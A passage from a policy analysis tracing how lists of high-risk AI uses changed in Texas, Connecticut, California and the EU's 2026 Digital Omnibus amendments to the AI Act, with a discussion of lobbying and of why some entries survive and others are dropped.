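Capriglione, a Republican, wanted to write a "red state model" that other conservative legislatures could copy. He filed House Bill 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, just before Christmas 2024. It banned some uses of AI outright and put duties on developers, distributors and deployers of any high-risk system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. Its list of high-risk uses was longer than Colorado's and covered criminal sentencing, household utilities, transport and elections as well as hiring, lending and housing.

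The technology industry and free-market and libertarian groups attacked the bill. On 14 March 2025 Capriglione replaced it with House Bill 149, which kept the name and dropped the list. TCAI's *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* attributes the change to the new president taking office that January, after which technology companies pressed harder against state rules and fellow Republicans turned against the bill. TCAI campaigns for AI regulation, so its account is partisan, but the dates are consistent with it. The opponents got the whole high-risk regime removed, so no surviving entry or definition shows what any one group asked for.

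The new bill did not mention high-risk systems and imposed few duties on private companies, as MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* noted. It prohibited building or using AI with certain intents, such as to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group or to incite crime. Most of its disclosure duties applied to government agencies. The House passed it by 146 votes to 3 (TCAI, *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

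Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas bill on 22 June 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In a message from his office, he said he was signing because federal law was still uncertain.

For the tool that ranks job applicants, HB 1709 would have required the vendor and the employer to run compliance programmes because of the tool's purpose. HB 149 doesn't require these programmes, and the vendor and the employer violate the act only if they intend to discriminate. Under the act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for a protected group, does not prove intent by itself. A ranking that puts older applicants at the bottom because the tool learned from past hiring would therefore be hard to challenge under HB 149, although ordinary employment discrimination law still applies.

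### Connecticut: from ten decisions to one

Connecticut first regulated the state government's own use of AI. In 2023 the legislature required the executive and judicial branches to carry out an impact assessment before implementing any system that uses AI, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2024). The law had no list of high-risk uses because it applied to every use, and the House passed it unanimously. Maroney then spent three years trying to extend regulation to private companies.

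| Version | Decisions covered | Influence threshold | Main duties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 2, February 2024 | Ten kinds | "Controlling factor" | Impact assessments, risk management, reasonable care | Rewritten |
| SB 2, as the Senate passed it in 2024 | Rewritten list, still including criminal cases | "Substantial factor" | Reasonable care and reporting | No House vote |
| SB 2, April 2025 | Shorter list | "Substantial factor" | Reasonable care for developers, integrators and deployers | Rewritten |
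| SB 2, as the Senate passed it in May 2025 | Much the same list | "Substantial factor" | Disclosure, correction and appeal | No House vote |
| SB 5, 2026 | Employment | Applies to employment tools only | Disclosure | Law |

Connecticut's 2024 bill grew stricter on one point as it moved through the legislature. The first version covered only tools specifically developed and marketed, or modified, to be a controlling factor in a decision (Connecticut General Assembly, 2024). The version that passed the Senate 24 to 12 covered any system that was a substantial factor when deployed, a change Colorado's legislators also made weeks later. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association remarked in *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* that the definition of a consequential decision had "changed multiple times". The House never voted on the bill because Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened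 a veto.

Maroney tried again in 2025. Connecticut General Assembly's *Committee Bill No. 2* (2025) no longer named criminal justice or essential goods, but it still covered insurance, legal services, health care and essential government services. As of April, the bill would have required, starting in October 2026, reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, according to Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 14 May the Senate removed the rules on general-purpose models and most of the duties on companies from the bill.

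Deployers of high-risk systems would still have had to tell people about the AI, let them correct their data and hear appeals. The amendment copied Colorado's 2024 definition of "substantial factor" almost exactly, so the bill still applied broadly, but it lost most of its requirements.

The association still had concerns because the amendment had also removed every exemption except one for organisations under the federal health privacy law. Any business using AI to interact with consumers would therefore have had to disclose that it was doing so (CBIA's *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025)). Lamont threatened another veto, and the House again declined to take up the bill. Legislators passed a ban on deepfake revenge pornography instead.

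In 2026 Maroney put employment rules into a larger package, Senate Bill 5, which also covered companion chatbots, frontier models, labels on synthetic content and a training academy. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 4 and the House by 131 to 17, and Lamont signed it in late May. Its employment provisions apply to systems deployed from 1 October 2027. According to Holland & Knight, these provisions require disclosure but not risk assessments or internal governance, and the law does not address algorithmic discrimination.

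An employer that uses the ranking tool in Hartford will therefore have to tell people about it, but nobody will have to check whether the ranking is fair. The new law places no equivalent duty on landlords or lenders that use AI to screen applicants.

### California: a regulator's list

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, introduced California's first broad bills. The first failed in 2023. Its successor, AB 2930, would have required impact assessments for automated tools that influenced decisions in many fields, including housing, health care and lending. Senate amendments narrowed it to employment in August 2024, late in the session, but it did not reach a final vote. Connecticut's employment provisions became law two years later without the impact assessments.

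Meanwhile, the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, was writing its own rules on automated decisions. Its draft gave people rights over "significant decisions" in eight areas: finance and lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment, health care, and essential goods or services. The draft covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision as well as technology that replaced one.

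The CalChamber (2025), the state's main business lobby, told the agency in February that it was exceeding its powers. It asked for three changes:

- the right to opt out should apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement
- the rules on behavioural advertising should go
- the rules on using personal data to train such technology should go

Other commenters argued that the definition could cover spreadsheets and calculators, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to be careful not to stifle the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

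The agency published a revised text on 9 May 2025, and its board approved the final rules in July. The rules cover technology that replaces "or substantially replaces" human decision-making, and Freshfields stresses that technology that only facilitates a decision is no longer covered. The rights to opt out, receive information and appeal apply only to significant decisions, so they do not cover advertising and training, as CalChamber had asked. The agency also deleted insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, accused the agency of caving to large companies after its first director left and Vinhcent Le, whom the group considered the board's strongest defender of privacy, was removed.

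The agency did not make every change businesses wanted. When some commenters said that even the revised definition was too broad, it replied that the definition was within its authority and suited to the law's purpose (California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*). It also kept a requirement that legislators in Colorado and Connecticut dropped, that companies carry out a risk assessment before using the technology for a significant decision (Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025)).

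The result for the ranking tool is close to what Virginia's vetoed test would have produced. An employer that invites the top ten applicants without further thought has to comply. An employer has a good case that the rules do not apply if its recruiters analyse the applications themselves and can overrule the ranking.

### AB 1018 shrinks and stalls

Bauer-Kahan returned in 2025 with AB 1018, sponsored by the service workers' union SEIU California and the campaign group TechEquity Action. It passed the Assembly by 50 votes to 16 on 2 June, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Automated decision systems* (2025). The bill would have required developers to evaluate their systems for bias and submit to outside audits, and allowed people to appeal against decisions. More than 70 organisations opposed it, and in September Bauer-Kahan postponed it until 2026 to allow more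 talks with them and with Newsom. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay partly to the industry's concerns.

The version of AB 1018 dated 28 August 2026 no longer required impact assessments or audits, and developers mainly had to give their customers instructions and technical information. Most duties to the people affected arose only after an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal or materially worse terms. Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, whereas the list of enforcers had previously also included district attorneys, the Civil Rights Department and the Labor Commissioner. CalMatters' *AB 1018* shows the successive texts together, with the deleted wording still visible.

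Seven decision areas remained: employment, education, housing, health care, financial services, government benefits and insurance. The bill now exempted health organisations covered by the federal privacy law and the use of a consumer credit score. It also freed employers from explaining rejections when software sorted CVs by "bona fide occupational qualifications". A vendor of the ranking tool would surely have argued that its product sorted CVs this way.

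Some of the new wording looks borrowed from the law Colorado had passed in May. Both texts refer to a person's "access to, eligibility for" and compensation for something, and both allow 60 days to fix a violation. The threshold was still broader than Colorado's, because a system only had to "make or facilitate" a decision.

The Orange County Business Council called the amendments "meaningful improvements" but still opposed AB 1018 because it would have added state-specific compliance costs and legal liability (OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026)). The Senate ordered the bill to third reading on 30 August. The session ended the next day with no recorded floor vote, so lawmakers would have to introduce a new bill.

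Unions did better with a bill confined to the workplace. Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and an employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate its output. These limits apply only to discipline and dismissal, so they do not cover tools that rank job applicants. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill and CalChamber opposed its "overly broad definitions". Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported that Newsom was expected to run for president and that labour leaders had said their support would depend on such bills. The unions won seven of the nine they wanted.

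### Which decisions stay on the lists

The table covers the points on which the lists are easiest to compare. It omits Texas's HB 149 because that law has no list.

| Decisions about | Virginia HB 2094, 2025 | Texas HB 1709, 2024 | Connecticut SB 2, February 2024 | Connecticut SB 5, 2026 | California privacy rules, draft to final | California AB 1018, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept | Yes |
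| Education | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Kept | Yes, narrowed |
| Lending and finance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Kept | Yes |
| Housing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Kept | Yes |
| Health care | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Kept | Yes, with exemptions |
| Insurance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Deleted | Yes |
| Government services | No | Yes | Yes | No | Never listed | Yes, narrowed |
| Legal services | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Never listed | No |
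| Criminal justice | Release decisions | Yes | Yes | No | Deleted | No |
| Essential goods | No | Utilities | Yes | No | Deleted | No |

Employment is the only area in every column, and when legislators cut a broad bill to a single subject, as in Connecticut and in California's AB 2930, they kept employment. Education, lending, housing and health care appear in every list that covers more than one field, although health care tends to stay on the list with hospitals and doctors exempt, as in Colorado's new law.

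Criminal justice and essential goods are usually the first uses removed from the lists. Colorado's Senate removed both within weeks, Connecticut's sponsor had dropped them by 2025, and California's privacy agency deleted them between its draft and its final rules. Virginia is the exception on criminal justice, since its bill covered decisions on parole and other release until it was vetoed.

Whether a list will include insurance or legal services is harder to predict. California's agency removed insurance from its rules, while the legislature kept it in AB 1018. Colorado kept insurance but dropped legal services in 2026.

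## The European rules reopened, 2025 to 2026

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act, whose duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date, on 27 July. It does not amend any entry in Annex III, so the list still has the 25 uses that negotiators settled in 2023. But it postponed the duties, stopped them from applying directly to machinery and narrowed a definition that one of the 25 entries depends on.

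### Why the Commission reopened the Act

The Commission mainly argued that the support companies needed was late. A provider of a high-risk system can show that it complies by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For example, a standard would give the vendor of a tool that ranks job applicants specific tests for meeting the Act's broad requirement for suitable data. The standards were not ready, and several governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules or the bodies that would check products. The Commission warned in its proposal that starting on time under these conditions would raise costs and slow innovation.

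The other reason was pressure over competitiveness. In a 2024 report, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, blamed excessive regulation for holding European companies back, and in October 2025 EU leaders asked for more laws to be simplified. According to the Council of the EU's announcement of the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission had put forward ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects from agriculture to chemicals. The AI Act was therefore one of many laws targeted, and the campaign did not begin with a complaint about any particular high-risk use.

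In the consultations, business groups wanted the high-risk rules to apply later, while non-governmental organisations and citizens disputed the need for a delay. Small firms asked more for guidance and practical tools than for legal changes, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026).

The Commission published no impact assessment for the amendments. It called them technical and said there were no policy options worth comparing, although it had compared five for the original bill. It estimated savings of up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would have come from removing companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI, and between €68 million and €204 million from the later dates. The delay in standards justified the later dates but had little to do with the staff training duty, so the consumer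 organisation BEUC reasonably said that the package went well beyond targeted changes.

The Commission also said that its amendments did not affect which AI systems the Act regulated. That was a fair description of the proposal, but Parliament and the Council then changed the proposal so that it did affect this.

### The proposal, the two positions and the law

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions. The table draws on Niestadt for the Commission's and the Council's texts, and on the European Parliament's official summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, for Parliament's. The last row concerns Annex I, which lists product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to AI in products covered by the Section A laws, such as toys and lifts.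 For products covered by the Section B laws, such as cars and aircraft, they apply only when the EU writes them into those laws.

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, March 2026 | Parliament, March 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
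| Start of duties for AI in products (originally 2 August 2027) | Twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of listed systems that use the Article 6(3) exception | Dropped | Kept in simpler form | Kept in simpler form | Kept, with two items fewer |
| Product laws in Annex I | Stay where they are | Stay where they are, with guidance on overlaps | Section A laws move to Section B | Machinery moves to Section B; the Commission may limit duties for the rest |

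The dates were settled before the two chambers began to negotiate. Under the Commission's plan, the duties could have started earlier than December 2027 if the standards had been ready early, but companies would have had only six months' warning. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the start tied to the standards. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted a full year between the standards' publication and the start, and the technology association CCIA Europe asked for the two fixed dates that became law. That request is weak evidence of CCIA's influence, because the Commission had already proposed the same dates as final deadlines.

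The new regulation also clarified the exemption for older systems. The Act mostly exempts systems already on sale when the high-risk duties start, and the regulation's recitals explain that one unit on the market by then is enough to qualify. If a vendor sells a single copy of its ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

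### Registration of exempted systems

The Commission wanted to end the duty to register listed systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3). It reasoned that such systems pose no significant risk, so registering them was a disproportionate burden. But until an authority reviews a system, the only evidence that its risk is low is the provider's own judgement, and the public EU database was the main way for outsiders to learn of that judgement.

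Many groups opposed the changes. Just before the proposal appeared, civil society groups published a letter asking the Commission not to reopen the AI Act at all, and in February 2026 they sent another about registration alone. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the deletion in a joint opinion, and BEUC and the Standing Committee of European Doctors also opposed it. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, supported most of the package but objected to leaving the classification "solely internal" to the provider.

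The Council of the EU restored the registration duty in its working draft of 5 March, *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), which called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Parliament's committees also restored it, so both chambers agreed with the Commission's critics on this point. The papers do not show whether the letters persuaded either chamber.

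The restored duty is weaker than the original because the database entry no longer has to include a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk, or a list of the member states where it is on sale. If a vendor exempts a tool that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistency, for example, the public will be able to see the vendor's name, the tool's purpose and the condition the vendor relies on, but not its reasoning. A national authority can still demand the full assessment, but it will have to find out for itself whether the tool is sold in its country.

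The groups failed to stop the postponement or a provision that lets more companies process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to look for bias. Previously only providers of high-risk systems could rely on the Act for this, but now deployers and the makers of other systems can too. The Council restored the condition that such processing be strictly necessary, which the data protection authorities had wanted. One argument for the wider permission is that a vendor whose product falls outside the high-risk class may also need such data to discover that the product discriminates.

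### Exempting whole industries

The hardest dispute was over products. Parliament's position would have moved the twelve laws in Section A to Section B, according to a summary written for medical device makers. These laws cover products such as machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. AI in these products would still have been called high-risk, but its makers would have had to meet the AI Act's requirements only after the EU had added them to the law covering each product.

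Several business organisations had asked for something close to this in a joint statement on 12 March, arguing that sectors already under product-safety law should have their AI rules set in that law too. At the Hannover industrial fair in April, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to push for exempting industrial AI where possible from what he called a "regulatory straightjacket", Reuters reported. The German engineering company Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation".

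The other member states did not follow Germany. On 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the Council had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI and was heading for open conflict with Parliament. The negotiators met on 28 April and gave up after 12 hours. *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (Bracy, 2026) cites a report by the MLex journalist Luca Bertuzzi that the talks broke down at about two in the morning over the move from Section A to Section B. *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (Foo, 2026) gives a slightly different account from people close to the negotiations, who said that some governments, as well as some members of Parliament, were insisting on the exemption. Both accounts could be true if Germany, and perhaps other states, were pressing within the Council for an exemption that its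 agreed position rejected.

Parliament was divided as well. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish conservative and one of its two rapporteurs, said the Council had to show it was serious about cutting bureaucracy. Brando Benifei, who had led the original negotiations for Parliament, warned that a complete shift would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". The Green member Kim van Sparrentak blamed German members of the centre-right European People's Party and the far right.

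The two sides disagreed about whether product law already deals with the risks that AI brings. One side argued that if a machine has passed its safety assessment, a second set of requirements on the same hazards adds paperwork and little safety. The Council argued in its March draft that the AI Act covers different hazards, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on the model, and that companies may already fold the extra checks into their existing procedures. The Council described the law at the time more accurately, since the complaint about duplication is strongest where a product law contains its own rules on AI, and the EU had yet to write most of those rules. Industry's complaint about cost is harder to judge. The trade association DigitalEurope put the unnecessary compliance costs at up to €31 billion, more than seventy times what the Commission expected its whole package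 to save in a year. The two figures do not measure the same thing, and DigitalEurope gave no breakdown in its comment on the talks.

The negotiators had reason to compromise, because without a new law by 2 August the original duties would have started without the standards in place. They reached a deal early on 7 May, a week before Colorado's governor signed the law that replaced that state's own list. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban*. The majority was much smaller than in March. The Council approved the deal on 29 June.

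### What machinery makers got, and what the others got

Only machinery moved to Section B. An AI system that stops a factory press when a hand comes too close is still high-risk, but the AI Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the EU's Machinery Regulation (not the AI Act's Annex III, which lists high-risk uses), in rules that apply by 2 August 2028. The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight, and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

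The regulation does not require the Commission to carry over the AI Act's duties on deployers. If it does not, the obligations of the factory that runs the press would come from machinery and workplace safety law. The Commission has also missed earlier deadlines under the AI Act, and if it misses this one, neither law will impose the full AI requirements on machines. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that their machines comply.

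For the eleven laws left in Section A, the regulation lets the Commission lift particular AI Act requirements for a product if the product's own law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must specify the systems, duties and conditions in delegated acts by 2 August 2027. Duplication, previously a political argument, is now tested separately for each requirement. For example, if toy-safety law required the same record-keeping as the AI Act, the Commission could exempt toy makers from the AI Act's version while keeping the Act's data rules in force.

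In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026), the Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about the deadline. It argued that new overlaps will appear as each sector writes its own AI rules, and that a fixed date might limit the exercise to a single round. The objection is sound because few product laws are likely to contain equivalent AI rules by August 2027. A review at that date may therefore find few overlapping requirements to remove, and companies would then ask legislators for broader exemptions.

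Medical devices may leave the high-risk class by another route, the Commission's separate proposal to revise the medical device laws. The Commission noted that the Omnibus did not affect this proposal. The European doctors' committee warned that such revisions could stop the AI Act's high-risk safeguards from applying to these devices. Anyone tracking the high-risk class will therefore have to follow amendments to product laws as well as to the AI Act.

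### A narrower "safety component"

AI inside a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component of that product and the product needs an outside safety check. The Act already defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The legislators thought that "safety function" was vague enough to pull in harmless features, and they changed the rules in four ways:

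- A component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose, as the provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or property.
- Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control do not count.
- Such systems do count, all the same, if their failure would endanger health and safety.
- A product that needs an outside check only because of other risks, such as radio interference, no longer meets the condition about outside checks.

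The Commission's proposal contained none of this. The change probably matters most to makers of connected consumer goods and industrial equipment, who can now exclude features like a voice assistant or a power-saving program from the high-risk category without arguing about each one.

The new rules on safety components also change what Annex III covers, although its wording stayed the same, because they apply throughout the Act. The Annex's entry on critical infrastructure covers AI used as a "safety component" in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Software that shuts a gas valve when pressure rises too far has a safety purpose, so it is high-risk. Software that forecasts demand so that the utility can buy gas more cheaply is meant to improve efficiency, and a wrong forecast would normally cost money but hurt nobody, so the entry does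 not cover it. Software that times traffic lights to shorten journeys is also meant to improve efficiency, but the rule on dangerous failures makes it high-risk if a fault could show green in two conflicting directions.

Property seems to have lost some protection. The definition still mentions it, but the rule that brings efficiency tools back into the class refers only to health and safety. A water network operator could argue that a pump optimiser whose failure might flood an empty warehouse is no longer a safety component, and the courts may have to decide.

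### How guidance can move the boundary

While legislators were changing the definitions, the Commission was writing guidelines on how to interpret them. Article 6(5) of the Act required it to publish the guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and opened it for comment. The draft has separate parts on general principles, products under Annex I and the uses in Annex III. The examples are not exhaustive, and the Commission may update them over time.

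Guidelines give the Commission a quicker way to affect the list than a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council has three months to block. Neither votes on guidelines. They are not binding, but the authorities that enforce the Act will probably start from them, and a company that departs from an example will have to explain why.

The draft's hiring examples show that guidance can both narrow and widen the high-risk class. The draft exempts software that extracts qualifications and dates from CVs if it only fills a searchable database, even though this is analysis in the ordinary sense of the word. It treats platforms that rank self-employed tradespeople as high-risk, though few people would say that a householder choosing a plumber online is recruiting. It also keeps the Article 6(3) exception narrow, since splitting a ranking tool into small modules or having a recruiter review its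 output does not change its high-risk status.

Guidance could also settle the unclear line between credit scoring and fraud detection without any change to the entry. If an official example treated a model that does both as fraud detection rather than credit scoring, many lenders would escape high-risk duties that would otherwise apply to them.

In November 2025 the Commission listed about a dozen sets of guidelines in preparation, including one on substantial modification of a system. That set could influence how authorities decide when an updated older tool loses its exemption, which may matter more than the start date for software that changes every few weeks. The regulation also requires guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the AI Act and the product laws fit together. The Commission objected to that deadline as well, saying that haste might produce unreliable advice. By contrast, Bertin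 Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, argued that the process of drafting AI Act guidelines takes too long and favours established companies.

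## Why entries are added, narrowed or dropped

Every list of high-risk uses that legislators have written in the EU, Canada, Brazil and the US states has included hiring. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media appeared in drafts in the EU, Canada and Brazil, but none of those entries has become law. The difference may be due to lobbying, the wording of the entries, the institutions that handled the bills, or outside events such as the release of ChatGPT.

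### Seven subjects compared

In the table, "stayed" means the subject was still on the list when the law passed or the bill stopped advancing. "Left" means legislators or regulators took it off.

| Subject | EU, 2021 to 2026 | Canada, 2022 to 2025 | Brazil's Senate, 2023 to 2024 | Colorado, 2024 to 2026 | Other US states, 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Stayed; narrowed for job adverts and task allocation | Stayed | Stayed; lost task allocation | Stayed; probably excludes contractors | Stayed on every list; the only subject left in Connecticut |
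| Credit | Stayed; excludes fraud detection | Stayed, within the class on services | Left | Stayed | Stayed in California's privacy rules; left in Connecticut |
| Insurance | Added, for life and health only | Stayed, within the class on services | No entry of its own | Stayed; most duties do not reach insurers | Left in California's privacy rules and in Connecticut |
| Content recommendation | Added by Parliament; left in the trilogue | Stayed | Added, then left | Never listed | No heading |
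| Policing and migration | Stayed; cut from 11 uses to 9 | Stayed; covers migration only in part | Stayed in part; some uses banned, migration narrowed | Criminal justice left within weeks | Criminal justice left in California's privacy rules and in Connecticut |
| Biometrics | Widened from one use to three | Stayed | Narrowed to emotion recognition | No heading | No heading |
| General-purpose AI | Text generators proposed in Parliament; left before its vote | Never listed; separate duties | Never listed; separate duties, later reduced | Never listed; separate duties left | Never listed; separate duties left Connecticut's 2025 bill |

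The Canadian column is the weakest evidence, because the committee never reached the AI clause and so could not vote down any entry. Texas and Virginia also provide little evidence about individual entries, because the Texas sponsor withdrew the whole list and Virginia's governor vetoed the whole bill.

### Who pays and who gains

The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. The political scientist Melnick applies this argument to clean air. Each citizen gains slightly from an environmental rule, while its costs fall heavily on relatively few companies, so lawmaking tends to under-represent citizens.

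James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, classified policies by how concentrated their benefits were, as well as their costs. *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford teaching page, sets out the resulting categories. When a few bear the costs and a few benefit, organised groups bargain with each other, as in telecommunications. When a few benefit and everyone bears the costs, the beneficiaries usually win. When a few bear the costs and everyone benefits, as when a legislature closes a loophole, the opponents are organised and the rule needs a champion who can rouse the public. Wilson called this last case entrepreneurial politics. He did not claim that industry always wins. According to *The Politics of Regulation*, a Contemporary Thinkers page about the book he edited in 1980, he had sent students into government agencies to test the theory, which he thought misguided, that companies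 capture their regulators.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that entries are likely to be narrowed or dropped if they burden a few well-organised bodies while spreading benefits thinly across the public. Entries covering credit, insurance, content recommendation and general-purpose AI fit this description. Those covering policing, migration and biometrics should also be vulnerable, because police forces are organised and the people their systems assess, such as suspects and asylum seekers, have little political weight. Employment entries should fare better, because the costs are spread over all employers and unions represent some of the people who benefit.

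The prediction holds for employment, for content recommendation, which negotiators dropped in both places where they settled the list, and for general-purpose AI, which no legislature has kept on a list. It fails for finance. The EU kept credit scoring and added insurance although insurers opposed it, and Colorado kept both. The prediction also fails for policing and biometrics in the EU, where nine police and border uses stayed on the list and the number of biometric entries tripled.

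Financial uses probably stayed on the lists because banks and insurers had easier options than getting them deleted. EU lenders got fraud detection excluded from the credit entry. Colorado treats insurers as compliant if they follow its separate law on insurers' algorithms, and it lets lenders reuse a notice that federal law already requires. Social media companies had no comparable option because the entry named their main product. In Brazil, by contrast, credit was dropped from the Senate's list altogether.

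Olson's argument fits the changes within the employment entry better than it fits the table as a whole. The EU limited task allocation to systems that rely on a worker's behaviour or personal traits, Brazil's Senate removed task allocation, and Colorado restricted its heading to employer-employee relationships. All three changes favour companies that assign jobs by app to drivers and couriers, who are scattered, often self-employed, and harder to organise than office or factory staff. Recruitment, which affects nearly every employer and nearly every voter of working age, stayed on the list in all three places. No record shows that app companies obtained the three changes, though at least one complained about the EU's entry.

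### What the lobbying counts measure

While the AI Act was being negotiated, companies and trade associations had far more meetings about AI with members of the European Parliament than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory analysed meeting records that Parltrack had collected from the Parliament's website on 12 October 2023. It counted a meeting as being about AI if the title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, and classified the lobbyists using public information. Members had registered 277 such meetings in 2023, and 185 of them were with companies and trade associations. That was two-thirds of the total, up from 56% in 2019–2022, while civil society's share fell from 13% to about a tenth. The busiest month was March 2023, with 67 meetings, when members were arguing over text generators.

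The imbalance at the Commission was greater. Of 97 meetings that senior officials held on AI, 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten. A follow-up by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the corporate share of such meetings in 2023 at 78%, compared with 87% in the first count. The first count was published in November and so missed the end of the year, which may explain the difference. An earlier report by the same group found at least 565 meetings on the Act between members of Parliament and business interests, PYMNTS reported.

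These counts are imperfect. Members of Parliament type in lobbyists' names by hand, so one organisation can appear under several names. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026) reports that only slightly over half of members keep records that researchers can reliably match with the EU's transparency register, where lobbyists declare their budgets and clients. A courtesy visit also counts the same as a meeting where someone hands over a redrafted article.

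Digital companies and associations have also declared more spending on EU lobbying, up from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), which reports a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Ten organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, accounted for €49 million of the 2025 total (Euronews (2025)). AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, and the largest technology companies averaged three lobbying meetings a day (MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025)). Totals based on the register are probably too low. In February 2025 Euronews (2025) called such totals conservative because only organisations spending more than €1 million have to disclose their budgets.

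These sums cover every digital law before the EU, so nobody can tell how much was spent on the AI Act, or on any one entry in Annex III. They also don't match the history of the list well. Declared spending grew by more than half between 2021 and 2025, yet the list went from 21 uses to 25, and the 2026 amendments removed none. Companies had more success that year with dates and definitions.

### From a request to an amendment

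Businesses want different rules from other groups, although the difference is one of degree. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed 505 of the 1,216 responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation, leaving out private citizens, organisations from outside the EU and respondents who gave no identity. For each respondent, they averaged the answers to six questions about worries over AI and six about compulsory requirements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

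| Group | Concern about AI | Support for strict requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Even companies rated compulsory requirements above "important" on average. The gap between companies and other respondents was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. But the questions were about requirements such as data quality and human oversight, and the Commission had not yet written its list of high-risk uses. The study measures what organisations wanted from a law in general, so it cannot show who got an entry changed.

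Requests from individual companies had mixed results. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Uber had called it "problematic" to class all AI used in employment as high-risk instead of judging case by case. The final Act allows case-by-case exceptions, but the profiling rule denies them to systems that evaluate workers. Uber gained most from the narrower wording on task allocation, which covers companies that favour highly rated drivers when assigning trips but not those that assign trips by distance alone. Snap, which makes Snapchat, objected to treating biometric categorisation as high-risk, but the negotiators added it to the list.

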